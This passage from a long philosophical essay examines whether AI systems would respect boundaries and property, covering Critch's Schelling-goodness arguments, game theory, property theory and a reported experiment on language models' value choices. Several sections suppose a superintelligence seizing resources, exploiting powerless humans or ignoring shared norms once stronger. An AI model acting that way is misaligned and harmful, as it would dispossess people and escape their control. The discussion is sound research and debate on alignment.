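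A mind needs protection during bargaining too. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023), a post that supports Critch, borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A seller hopes to get $500 to $800 for a used computer, and a buyer is willing to pay $400 to $600. They would normally settle at around $550, but a buyer who can tell from the seller's manner that she is happy with the offer will push the price lower. This buyer has crossed no boundary under Critch's mathematical definition, because the seller revealed the information through her own expressions and gestures, which are among her actions. An AI that was very good at reading people could win most of its negotiations this way.

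### Owners fight, intruders yield

Respect for ownership can also arise without bargaining. John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker showed how in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), a study of fights between animals that differ in some way both can notice, such as which arrived first.

In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a prize, and each either fights or yields. If only one fights, it takes the prize. If both yield, they share it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is injured. Let the prize be worth 2 and the injury cost 4, so that a fight is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 to each side. Now suppose every animal follows the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder", and each is the owner half the time. A newcomer to this population would earn the following:

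| Newcomer's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yield as owner, fight as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

No newcomer does better than the animals that follow the rule, so the rule is stable. The animals only have to want the prize and dislike injury. They don't have to share values or understand why the rule exists.

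But the game gives ownership no special role. If every animal yielded as owner and fought as intruder, the same payoffs would make that rule stable, and an animal that defended its territory would earn 0. Agents may all have reason to follow some rule about who gives way, but no reason to prefer the rule that protects owners. An AI that joined a society where newcomers took whatever they wanted would do best to do the same.

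In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden argued that people usually favour possession because it is easy to notice. When several rules would work equally well, people settle on one that everybody notices, and the connection between a person and what she already holds is easy to see. This explanation is plausible for a coat or a house, but less helpful for Rosa's well, where people could notice who dug it, who has drunk from it longest or whose field it stands in.

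The supporter's post of 2023 argues that boundary norms are not arbitrary, because groups that keep them do better. Its example is "angle shooting" in poker, in which a player pretends to match a bet but puts in less than the full amount. If the others at the table tolerate this, the sensible response is to leave for a table that doesn't, so crooked tables lose players to honest ones. This is a good explanation of why groups with norms outlast groups without them, but it doesn't explain which norms they will have. Bluffing also plants a false belief in an opponent's mind, yet it is central to poker, and players decided to count it as skill and angle shooting as cheating.

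In this game, the rule about owners also lasts only while an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury sets an animal back 2, rule-followers average 2 against each other. An animal that always fights them gets 4 as owner and ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 as intruder, for an average of 2.5, so fighters spread and the rule collapses. Once every animal fights, each averages only 1, but none can do better by going back to the rule alone.

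### Meeting in Paris without a telephone

Critch's later work tries to show that agents would settle on boundaries even if they had almost nothing in common. It uses the idea of a focal point, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), which is the option people pick when they want to match each other's choice but cannot communicate. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch imagines two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not agreed on a place or time, and the phone network is down. He expects most people to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to expect it.

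A reader who had lived in Paris for most of their life commented that they would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its roads. The reader then asked Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Critch welcomed the example and replied that people belong to several groups at once, and that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing the answers that are focal in each.

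Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) applies the idea to civilisations too far apart ever to exchange a signal. "Acausal" means that neither can affect the other, though each can still reason about what the other would conclude. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Civilisations that cannot communicate can still work out which norms others would endorse.
2. It is more useful to look for norms that very many would endorse than to imagine a private deal with one of them.
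3. Norms of that kind have to be simple and rest on something all the civilisations have in common.
4. Moral beings everywhere need boundaries in order to exist and function.
5. Respect for boundaries is therefore probably one of the shared norms.

Critch uses "respecting a boundary" to mean approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He contrasts "You should get my consent before entering my home" with the norm that people should copy each season's fashions. Many people find the fashion norm shallower, and he thinks this is because it doesn't involve a boundary. He also gives a larger-scale example, that aliens should obtain humanity's consent in some way before visiting Earth.

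Some of his other examples involve more than staying out. He writes that if one person opens her mind to another, the other should put in beliefs that are true and helpful. Few people would object, but deciding what is helpful requires a view of what is good for her. He also says one company should not have free access to another's bank accounts, which assumes that companies and banks exist.

A reviewer of the essay agreed with much of it, including the point that distant civilisations would reason about each other instead of running computationally intensive simulations. The reviewer found it "somewhat plausible but far from clear" that boundaries would play a key role, and observed that Critch had produced few convincing mathematical models to support the idea. The norms of distant civilisations might also depend on facts nobody on Earth knows. If most of them hated logarithmic spirals,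 for example, there would be a norm against such spirals, and humanity would be breaking it without knowing.

The hawk-dove game is a small model of the kind the reviewer wanted, but it supports only part of Critch's argument. It shows that selfish agents can keep either a rule of respecting boundaries or the opposite rule.

### Whether stealing is bad everywhere

Critch's February 2026 essay tries to close this gap by arguing that one answer is better than its opposite. It defines "Schelling-good" through a guessing game in which beings from a very wide range of successful civilisations are asked separately whether a behaviour is good or bad. Each tries to give the most common answer and knows that the others are doing the same. The behaviour is Schelling-good if the most common answer is "good". These verdicts are *pro tanto*, meaning they count for or against an act without settling whether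 to do it. If lying is bad in this sense, a plan that involves lying may still be worth carrying out.

His main example is stealing, which he defines as violating the resource boundaries of an agent capable of coordinating with others, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has five steps:

1. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where they are, from a cell to a civilisation, so norms against stealing help groups survive and grow at every scale.
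2. It is hard to describe a successful civilisation that openly holds stealing to be good, because its members would spend so much on guarding their things.
3. The difference between these two cases is simple enough for almost any intelligent being to notice.
4. Beings who are trying to match one another's answers will expect the others to notice it too, which makes each more confident of answering "bad".
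5. "Bad" is therefore the answer on which they would converge.

The fourth step can turn a slight lean into near-certainty. Suppose 60% of civilisations lean towards "bad" before they think about one another. A majority will lean that way in about 75% of random samples of 11, and in about 98% of random samples of 101. Any civilisation that knew of the lean could therefore answer "bad" with confidence, even if it had leaned towards "good" itself. The same reasoning would amplify a slight lean towards "good" just as much, so the conclusion depends on the first two steps.

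Those steps are persuasive partly because the definition requires so little. Critch says it excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone knows what to expect. It also seems to exclude a lord taking a third of the harvest every autumn, since the peasants expect this even though they never agreed to it. By the same reasoning, an AI that took whatever it wanted would not be stealing if it followed a published schedule.

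The argument also doesn't assume any particular system of property. Critch points out that even a fully communal society needs stable expectations about who may use what. This helps him answer the charge that the norm is covertly capitalist, but it makes the norm less useful for settling actual disputes, since two people can agree that stealing is bad while each accuses the other of stealing the same well.

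*Schelling Goodness* extends the argument from stealing to consent and freedom. Among its further verdicts is that it is good to prefer "bargaining, consent, and clear signaling over unilateral seizure". Critch deliberately omits the detailed arguments for these verdicts because he would find it more reassuring if people and AI systems could derive the verdicts independently. He does argue that threatening another civilisation to make it give up its values is bad for the same reasons that killing and stealing are, applied to civilisations instead of individuals. The shared norms therefore limit how they can be enforced, and they leave local populations some freedom to explore their own ideas of what is good. How much of that freedom a population owes its own members is a separate question.

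Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it. He has known communities where everyone would have guessed that "premarital sex is bad" was the expected answer, yet most people were having premarital sex. Recognising a boundary rule is therefore not enough to meet the second test of neutrality, which is whether agents with any values would *accept* the rule. A missionary could recognise that most civilisations would call forced conversion bad and still conclude that they are wrong.

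One commenter suspected that if players were asked whether to follow their own morality or the Schelling answer, the Schelling answer would be to follow their own morality. Critch thought this sounded reasonable. He asks only that agents give the shared verdicts some weight, on the practical grounds that an agent that follows simple, widely recognised norms will find more partners and devote fewer resources to hostile relations. The missionary may well care about both benefits, but he may care more about saving souls.

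### A norm for creatures like us

Several critics think the shared answer reflects the human situation more than Critch allows. One commenter pointed out that a society might condemn stealing from its own members but celebrate stealing from outsiders. Critch replied that groups belong to larger groups, which can flourish through trade or be ruined by raiding, so the argument applies again at the next level. He conceded that if beings had to say which kind of theft was better, stealing from outsiders might be the focal answer.

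The writer Wei Dai raised a deeper objection, drawing on his use of AI agents to write code. He regularly shuts the agents down and takes back their resources when they go wrong, and they do the same to the smaller agents that work for them. A civilisation of countless agents with a single shared purpose might do this all the time. It might think that asking permission wastes resources, or never think of stealing as a moral question. Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" matters to humans because they cannot make others share their values, and because a thief cannot create loyal helpers to make full use of what he takes. A superintelligence might have neither limitation.

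Critch answered that if Dai constantly interrupts his agents, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the whole system, so nobody is stealing. He also denied having chosen stealing because humans care about it, saying he had started from the mathematics of boundaries and looked for the English word for taking things out through one. Redrawing the boundary deals with the coding agents fairly well, but if a shared purpose is enough to merge many agents into one, a conqueror who converted everyone to his own values would leave no boundaries to violate. His taking would look like stealing only while it was going on.

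Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the more general assumption that rational agents would converge on one set of values if conditions were good enough. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they treat norms as conventions that particular communities maintain, and argue that AI systems should fit the community they are in. For example, a visitor who walks in without knocking might be considered rude in one village and family in the next. Critch can accept this, because he expects each population to have its own focal answers under the broad cosmic ones. But an AI deciding whether to knock still has to know the local convention.

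### What language models chose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has an idea close to Critch's. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he suggests that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", whatever powers dominate the universe at the largest scale, may form a set of norms. People might then have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that follows these norms.

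*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) tries to guess what such norms would be. It proposes a minimal set that reflective, cooperative civilisations might favour:

- keep accurate beliefs;
- give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged;
- put preventing extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with others who reason in similar ways;
- prefer choices that can be undone.

The list does not include respect for boundaries, and its second and third items could easily require interference. It is only one writer's guess, but that writer attempted the same exercise as Critch and arrived at a different focal point.

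A companion piece, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), tested how language models respond to the idea. ("ECL" is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the theory that an agent should cooperate because similar agents elsewhere will probably make the same choice.) The experiment began with a document of 37 clauses modelled on the principles Anthropic had published for its models. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to every clause. Five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-based and Kyoto School ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host, according to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. The experimenter combined their proposals into "constitutions" that expressed either 10% or 90% confidence in the cosmic host.

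The models were then given 30 scenarios, either with a constitution to read first or without one. Other language models had written the scenarios, based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario, the models ranked three options, one favouring human welfare, one the reduction of suffering, and one the cosmic norms, whatever those might be. The models were leading ones from early 2026, and most tests were run three times.

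Without a constitution, the models' preferences depended heavily on their developer. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare and OpenAI's GPT models towards reducing suffering. Claude Opus models put the cosmic option first in 3–7% of cases, GPT models in 0–11%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 18%. The constitution with 90% confidence raised Gemini's figure to 35% but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 3 percentage points. Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies many agents could share. It raised Gemini's figure even more, by 25 points, which suggests that the model was responding to the reasoning and not just to the cosmic vocabulary.

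In a scenario called "Empathy Engine", trillions of simulated beings suffer to keep a machine for cosmic cooperation running. Several models switched from favouring the cosmic option to preventing suffering after being given the 90% constitution, because it also gave absolute priority to preventing severe harm. One version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 produced the argument that no trustworthy partner would accept such suffering as collateral damage.

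These results don't support the idea that intelligent systems naturally share values. The models had learned from much of the same human writing, yet their preferences still differed by company. But the samples were small, the scenarios were strange, and none of the options was simply to respect boundaries. The models also gave their own preferences, while Critch's claim is about agents trying to match each other's answers. A direct test would ask models from different companies to give the answer they expected the others to give. If they all said that stealing is bad, their shared training data would be an obvious explanation, and their agreement wouldn't show that they would refrain from stealing.

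### When one side is much stronger

The arguments from bargaining and from animal contests assume that the parties can hurt each other. Suppose that in the hawk-dove game, with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, one animal wins 90% of its fights. As an intruder, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 from attacking an owner who fights back, and 0 from yielding. The owner can expect 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.4 from fighting, so it does better to run. In this version of the game, any animal with more than a two-thirds chance of winning has no reason to respect ownership.

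Better defences could restore the rule by making attacks use up more of the attacker's resources. If the attacker wins 90% of the time, its loss from a failed attack would have to exceed 18 instead of 4. Encryption is one such defence, since breaking it can take a very large amount of computing power. But a much stronger attacker may not need to break it, because he can threaten the person who knows the password.

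*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms from domination. A norm persists because several parties expect one another to keep it, while domination is when a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself. By this definition, a superintelligence and the humans living beside it might have no norms between them, only terms that the superintelligence chose.

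A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* raised the same objection by asking, as a question for Critch's guessing game, whether it is good or bad to exploit beings who can feel but have no effective power. The commenter answered "good". Critch replied that most beings would call such exploitation bad, because beings would want a kind of "cosmic insurance" against becoming powerless themselves. He was less confident of this than of the verdict on stealing.

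The value of that insurance depends on how likely a civilisation is to end up powerless. Suppose it gains 10 by exploiting the weak and would lose 100 if others exploited it. It should support a rule against exploitation if its chance of ending up powerless is more than 1 in 11 (about 9%). Most human societies have good reason to fear that, but a superintelligence that expected to remain the strongest agent within reach might put its chance far lower.

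Critch gives such an AI a reason for doubt. He thinks it reasonably likely that Earth is inside a simulation or a "vivarium", a world made and observed by outsiders, and that these outsiders would judge its inhabitants by how they treat others. Even if Earth isn't inside one, its descendants may meet aliens who judge them the same way. The commenter expected the first powerful aliens to be expansionist and pragmatic, and noted that no outsiders have stepped in to stop cruelty on Earth. An AI that found Critch's scenario likely would have a motive for restraint, but that motive would depend on its beliefs about beings nobody has observed.

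Even an AI that accepted the norm might give human boundaries very little weight. Another commenter saw why agents of roughly similar power would respect each other's boundaries, but wanted a better reason to extend this to grass. Critch replied that grass has almost no moral value, which is different from none. That seems right about grass, but it is less reassuring as a model for a superintelligence, which could give people as little weight as people give grass. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* similarly worried that distant civilisations might not think humanity advanced enough to count, or might already have dismissed it because of how it treats animals.

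Critch does not claim that any of this would make AI safe. In *Acausal normalcy*, he strongly suspects that the shared norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. In his 2026 essay, he also accepts that an AI with enough freedom and too little interest in morality can ignore them.

### An openly liberal defence

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends respect for boundaries as part of a liberal ethic that people already have for living with agents whose values differ from theirs. He doubts that its structure is natural enough for many agents to converge on it, and he does not regard it as a neutral arbiter.

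Carlsmith starts with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips. AI researchers often say that its problem is having the wrong values, but Carlsmith separates two complaints: it kills people and takes what is theirs, and it fills the future with something worthless. He argues that a strict utilitarian with enough power would share the first fault, because human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms that could be producing pleasure.

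To isolate the second complaint, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal would not object to this. He then supposes that they are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and by entirely fair means become so rich and numerous that they control most of what happens to distant galaxies. Everyone else keeps secure and very generous territory of their own. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all the reachable universe into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares stopping the sect to racing another country to settle empty land, which would not justify the violence that fighting off an invader would.

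Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do within their own sphere "meddling preferences". The missionary has them, and so does anyone who wants the whole world to be as good as possible. Carlsmith's liberal asks the missionary to be tolerant because tolerance is a good way to treat people. She does not claim that he would get more of what he wants by giving up his meddling preferences. She will still cross a boundary to stop child abuse or genocide, usually because someone inside it is violating another person's boundary.

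Carlsmith asks what makes agents respect boundaries, and in the usual story of AI catastrophe he finds only two possible answers, hard power and ethics. The AI in that story has all the power and lacks the ethics, so nothing stops it from crossing boundaries. He argues that many humans would leave a peaceful neighbour alone for ethical reasons, even if they were strong enough to take everything. On this view, designers have to instil respect for boundaries in AI. Critch's warning that AI may not obey the shared norms on its own leads to much the same practical conclusion. Unlike Carlsmith, though, Critch thinks one could tell an agent without such ethics that restraint is in its interest.

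Carlsmith sees practical advantages too. Free societies attract talent, which he suggests helps explain why so many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. Secure boundaries also save the resources that would be spent fighting over them. But he notes that these benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks there may be important stages in AI development when humans and AI systems are that evenly matched, and when offering those systems a fair stake in the future would give them a reason to cooperate. Any bargain made then would have to last after the AI became stronger, when its ethics might be the only thing that made it keep the terms.

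Carlsmith's version of the rule assumes less than Critch's, since it can be right even if no alien would ever agree with it, but it gives up the claim that agents with any values would accept it. Carlsmith also concedes that it leaves hard questions open, such as whether wild animals have a right to their territory, whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples, and when exactly something becomes "someone's". Rosa and Karl would have to settle that last question before either could be tolerant about the well.

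## Property: drawing boundaries beyond the body

Critch listed a family's fence alongside skin and the cell membrane, but a fence marks a boundary only if somebody is entitled to the land behind it. Skin is where the body stops and the air begins, in any country and under any law. An observer can also find the fence between Rosa's farm and Karl's, but if Karl's grandfather moved the posts ten metres one night, the true boundary may now run through open grass. Surveying the fence would therefore not settle which of them should have a nearby well.

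Lakin nevertheless suggested in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that it might be possible to formalise and enforce physical property rights. Control is the obvious physical fact to build on. *Property's Boundaries* (Toomey, 2023) argues that ownership is a descriptive relationship of absolute control, and that judges can use it to decide whether people can own such things as embryos, genes or personal data. That might show what kinds of things people can own, but not who owns a particular thing. A thief who steals an encryption key has complete control of the file it opens. Saying that the file still isn't his requires a rule about how control may pass from one person to another, and people disagree about such rules.

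### Protecting the boundaries in the law books

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono suggests matching AI systems to the boundaries the law currently protects, rather than only to those that builders could derive objectively. He guessed that objective boundaries might still be enough for preserving life.

If an AI protected property boundaries as current law defines them, its builders could avoid many philosophical questions about ownership. Land registries and courts already exist, and people have arranged their lives around them. But the AI would also make current boundaries much harder to change. In 1850, American law protected plantations and counted the people enslaved there as part of the owner's property. The Fugitive Slave Act of that year required officials to help return those who escaped. An AI built to match the law would have hunted them down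 more reliably than marshals did. Similarly, if a family lost its farm to a corrupt official shortly before such an AI started work, the AI would keep them off the land without lapses or exceptions.

If the AI instead followed the law as it changes, it would offer no protection against lawmakers, who could pass a statute taking a minority's land and have the AI enforce it.

Perfect enforcement would also stop some of the ways law develops. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) describes an English pub that ventilated its cellar through a well in a neighbour's yard. When the neighbour blocked the well, a judge ruled that the pub had acquired a right to the air, because it had used the well for over forty years and the yard's owners must have known. A machine that blocked every unauthorised use on the first day would have prevented that right from arising.

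Property lines can be ambiguous, and people's intuitions about them do not always favour exclusion. Blomley found this in *The Boundaries of Property*, which used evidence about gardening in Vancouver to test some legal scholars' assumption that ordinary people read a property line as a simple instruction to keep out. An AI that enforced every garden boundary to the centimetre might be stricter than the gardeners on either side wanted.

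### Whether non-interference can justify property

Defenders of private property often say that it leaves people alone, while other arrangements interfere with them. If so, a rule of non-interference would itself give designers a reason to protect property. The objection is that this reasoning is circular:

1. Interfering with somebody means crossing what is hers without permission.
2. Outside the body, what is hers depends on a theory of entitlement, such as first possession, need or the decision of a legislature.
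3. Nobody can therefore tell whether an act interferes until they have chosen a theory.
4. Whichever theory they choose, enforcing its entitlements will not count as interference.
5. Non-interference is therefore no reason to choose one theory over another.

Suppose a guard robot stops a woman from walking across a field. If the field belongs to a farmer and nobody else has rights over it, she was interfering with him and the robot defended him. If she and the other villagers have a right of way across it, the robot interfered with her. The physical events are the same in both cases, so who interfered with whom depends on the baseline, the assignment of entitlements against which an act counts as interference.

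A defender can try to avoid the circularity by defining interference as physically stopping people from doing things, without mentioning ownership. Who interferes is then a purely factual question, but protecting property turns out to involve a lot of interference.

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American legal scholar Robert Hale answered the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property only prevents other people from using force against the owner. Hale pointed out that the law also stops people who use no force, such as someone who quietly eats a bag of the owner's peanuts.

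The same law governs how people without property make a living. Hale observed that although no law forbids eating in general, property law forbids a penniless man to eat any food that actually exists unless its owner agrees. He can't grow his own, because in a settled country all the land is off limits to him too. So he works for an owner, on terms the owner has a large part in setting. An AI that guarded farmers' barns would enforce this arrangement by turning hungry people away, even though Dalrymple's rule would not count the loss of food sources as a violation against them.

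Hale used "coercion" as a neutral term. He thought workers also coerce employers when they threaten to leave, and that nearly all incomes result from such pressure.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, made a similar argument against people who say that the poor lack means but not freedom. He accepted their definition of freedom as the absence of interference, but argued that poverty does involve interference. In one of his examples, a woman too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow is able to walk onto the train, but the conductor will put her off. Cohen also described two people whom officials stop from boarding a plane, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. The airline blocks the second just as the state blocks the first. He concluded that a distribution of property is "a distribution of rights of interference", and that money is largely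 a means of removing that interference.

Cohen did not conclude that a society with money is worse than others, since every society permits some things and prevents others. The point also has support outside the left. *More on Property, Freedom, and Coercion*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, accepts that property rights are enforceable licences to interfere with other people, whether the property is land or something people have made.

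*Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent reply to Hale, objects that his reasoning proves too much. The law also stops people from taking one another's organs, so by Hale's logic a woman who refuses to give up a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. A concept that covers her refusal can't pick out the arrangements worth criticising. The reply proposes accepting that all exclusion restricts somebody and asking how much each restriction matters. For example, being shut out of the only workplace in a company town matters a lot, while being turned down by one of many employers usually doesn't.

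That is a sensible way to judge an economy, but a boundary rule based on it would require ranking restrictions by importance, and no measurement of information flow can provide that ranking.

### The confectioner and the doctor

Coase used an 1879 court case to argue that physical causation doesn't settle who is interfering with whom, even though noise travels from a machine to a listener and not the other way.

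A confectioner in Wigmore Street in London had long used two large mortars in his kitchen, one of them for more than 60 years. A doctor moved into a house behind the confectioner's and had no trouble for eight years. Then he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the kitchen, and the noise of the mortars kept him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the judges ordered the confectioner to stop.

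Coase thought the court had to decide which man to allow to harm the other. Letting the confectioner's noise continue would harm the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner. Most people would describe this as the confectioner harming the doctor, which Coase thought hid the choice. He concluded that both men caused the problem, since the noise troubled the doctor only because he had chosen to put his consulting room there.

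He added that, if bargaining costs nothing, the decision affects who pays but not what happens. Suppose the machines are worth £300 a year to the confectioner, and quiet is worth £200 to the doctor. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can buy his permission for, say, £250 and keep the machines running. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the machines still run, because the doctor can't offer enough to stop him.

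| Who has the right | Do the machines run? | Confectioner's gain | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes, with permission | £50 | £250 |
| Confectioner | Yes | £300 | £0 |

Bargaining between real neighbours takes time and often fails. AI agents that negotiated for people could make it much easier, and the initial entitlements would then matter less for how people use things, though just as much for who ends up rich. Coase stressed that people can't trade rights until someone has decided who has them.

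Another of Coase's cases is harder for a boundary rule, because the harm occurred without anything crossing the property boundary. In 1876 a man's neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. This blocked the airflow, and his chimneys, which had worked well for decades, began to fill his rooms with smoke. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges overturned the decision, and one of them said he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting a fire. An AI that looked only for intrusions would have sided with the appeal judges. Coase thought the wall and the fire were equally necessary to the result.

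*What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) revisits Brian Simpson's 1996 argument that Coase made legal errors in his treatment of the confectioner's case, and that these errors revealed ethical faults in his whole approach. A punch illustrates the ethical worry. A ban on punching frustrates the man who wants to punch, but hardly anyone would say that he and his victim are harming each other, because people already agree that the victim's face is his own. Coase's argument is strongest where people have no such agreement, as with the air above a roof, and those are also the cases in which a boundary rule would need help deciding where the boundary lies.

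### First acquisition and its proviso

John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) contains the oldest attempt to derive property in land from ownership of the body, without assuming any property in land. Locke argued that each person owns his body and therefore his labour. When he works on something that nobody owns, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his own, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. If this argument works, a boundary rule can start with the body and derive the boundaries of property from it.

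Nozick doubted the part about mixing. If he poured a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, he asked, would he come to own the sea, or would he just have wasted his juice? He did keep a version of the condition about leaving enough, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, after noticing a problem with the strict reading. Suppose eleven settlers arrive one at a time on an island with ten plots:

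1. The tenth settler takes the last plot and leaves none for the eleventh, so he breaks the proviso.
2. The ninth therefore left the tenth no plot that he could rightfully take, so the ninth broke it too.
3. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first.

On the strict reading, then, nobody may own anything that will eventually run out. Nozick's weaker proviso requires only that taking a thing leave others no worse off than if it were still free for all to use. The eleventh settler has no land, but he may earn more on somebody's farm than he could have gathered in the wild. The weaker proviso still forbids someone from taking the only water hole in a desert and charging what he likes. Nozick applied it to purchases as well, so it would restrain D'Alessandro's monopolist AI.

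Cohen replied in his work on self-ownership that the weaker proviso uses a baseline that favours whoever claims a resource first. Suppose Ann and Ben each gather 10 sacks of grain a year from an open field. Ann fences it and organises the work, and together they now produce 30 sacks. She keeps 18 and pays Ben 12. Ben has gained 2, so the proviso is satisfied. But if Ben had fenced the field first and organised the work equally well, he would have been the one keeping 18. And if they had owned the field jointly from the start, he could have withheld his consent until she offered him 15.

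Cohen therefore questioned whether the world starts out unowned. Gordon, in *Analytical Marxism versus Libertarian Rights*, denies that libertarians beg the question by starting from unowned land. Joint ownership needs an argument too, since it would give every person a veto over every field. But the rule that anyone may take unowned land also assigns rights, because it lets the newcomer fence the field and gives Ben no say.

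### Ownership as a convention

The philosopher David Hume thought that property needed no such origin. He compared it to two men rowing a boat, who row in time without promising each other anything. People leave one another's possessions alone because each expects the others to do the same, and all gain from the peace. This avoids the circle, because the baseline is whatever people already expect, whether or not it is just. The rule that owners fight and intruders yield works in the same way, and so does the opposite rule.

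In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that people should let AIs own property so that they come to depend on the same property system as everyone else. In his view, killing or robbing humans would then undermine a system that was extremely valuable to the AIs. An AI might also fear that if other AIs could dispossess humans, it would be next.

This protects people only to the extent that taking one group's property endangers everyone else's, which it often hasn't in the past. European settlers in North America took land from the people who lived there while their courts carefully enforced the settlers' own titles. The settlers could do this because everybody could tell the two groups apart, and AIs could tell humans from AIs just as easily. Assadi's argument would be stronger in an economy where AIs and people shared so many companies and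 debts that no seizure could single out the humans.

Even if the convention succeeded, it would protect only what people already had. If someone had no possessions, an AI would have only her body to respect.

### A person with nowhere to stand

Given these difficulties, designers could drop property and protect only bodies. Some philosophers already treat the two very differently. *Property and Freedom*, a law journal essay, quotes a book on taxation in which Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny that property rights are related to the right to speak one's mind, practise a religion or act on one's sexual inclinations. A rule limited to bodies would also come close to passing the first test of neutrality, since people with opposed politics can agree on where a body ends.

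The hard case is a woman whose body nobody touches but who owns nothing. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991), explains her position in four steps:

1. Everything a person does, she has to do somewhere.
2. If she is not free to be in a place, she is not free to do anything there.
3. If all land were private and no owner would admit her, she would not be free to be anywhere.
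4. She would therefore not be free to do anything at all.

Waldron remarked that if all land were private, a homeless person would not have permission to exist, since whatever exists has to be somewhere. Real cities avoid this because they have streets, parks and bridges that belong to everybody. He argued that lawmakers were undermining this protection by banning sleeping, washing and cooking in public places. Those bans leave a homeless person no lawful place to do what every human body has to do, though they look fair to people who can do these things at home.

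Suppose an AI protects only people's bodies, and a woman who has touched nobody is asleep in a stranger's barn. If the owner's guards drag her out, they cross her bodily boundary, so the AI would have to stop them. By the same reasoning, it would have to let anyone walk into anyone else's kitchen and eat their food, which would in effect abolish property. If the AI instead lets the guards remove her, it treats trespass as a reason to lose bodily protection, and so relies on a theory of who is entitled to what. Either way, an AI that enforces bodily boundaries has to take a position on property.

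Owners could also keep her out without touching her, by locking every door and gate. This reverses Dalrymple's concrete case, since she is shut out of every building instead of shut inside one. His test might count this as a violation too, because a model of how people typically live would presumably include having somewhere to lie down.

This suggests adding a modest requirement to the bodily rule, that everyone have a place to sleep, wash and eat without asking permission. Biology determines much of what such a place must provide, and people who disagree about almost everything else all need one. But somebody has to provide the land, and the requirement doesn't determine who that should be or who owns everything beyond this minimum.

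### Stars that belong to nobody

Nobody has lived near another star, so there are no property records, long-standing uses or customs there to settle competing claims. Existing law gives only a partial answer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies, but an American law of 2015 lets citizens own the material they extract from them. That distinction matters today, but it would mean very little if a machine could take a whole planet apart, because the planet would become extracted material.

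Writers on advanced AI have begun to propose rules for this situation. Forethought proposes spacecraft watchmen that would enforce property rights, but they could protect a claim to a star only after someone decided what makes such a claim valid. Neyman proposes a ban on early claims, which would give people time to decide. Carlsmith imagines paperclip-lovers who come to control distant galaxies by entirely fair means, which assumes that a galaxy can be acquired fairly.

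Suppose a company sends a probe to settle an empty star system, and a watchman turns it back. Whether the company or the watchman interfered depends on the baseline we use to judge interference.

| Baseline | Who interfered |
|---|---|
| Stars belong to nobody until someone arrives | The watchman, with the company |
| Stars belong to everyone jointly | The company, with everyone who had not agreed |
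| Each person is entitled to an equal share | The watchman, if the company stayed within its members' shares; otherwise the company |

A probe that builds copies of itself could suddenly break Locke's proviso by using up the Milky Way's stars, even though there are at least 100 billion of them. If one probe keeps doubling and each copy settles a different star, the probes will have taken only about 1% of 100 billion stars after 30 doublings. Anyone who objected at that point could be told that plenty was left, but seven more doublings would use up the rest.

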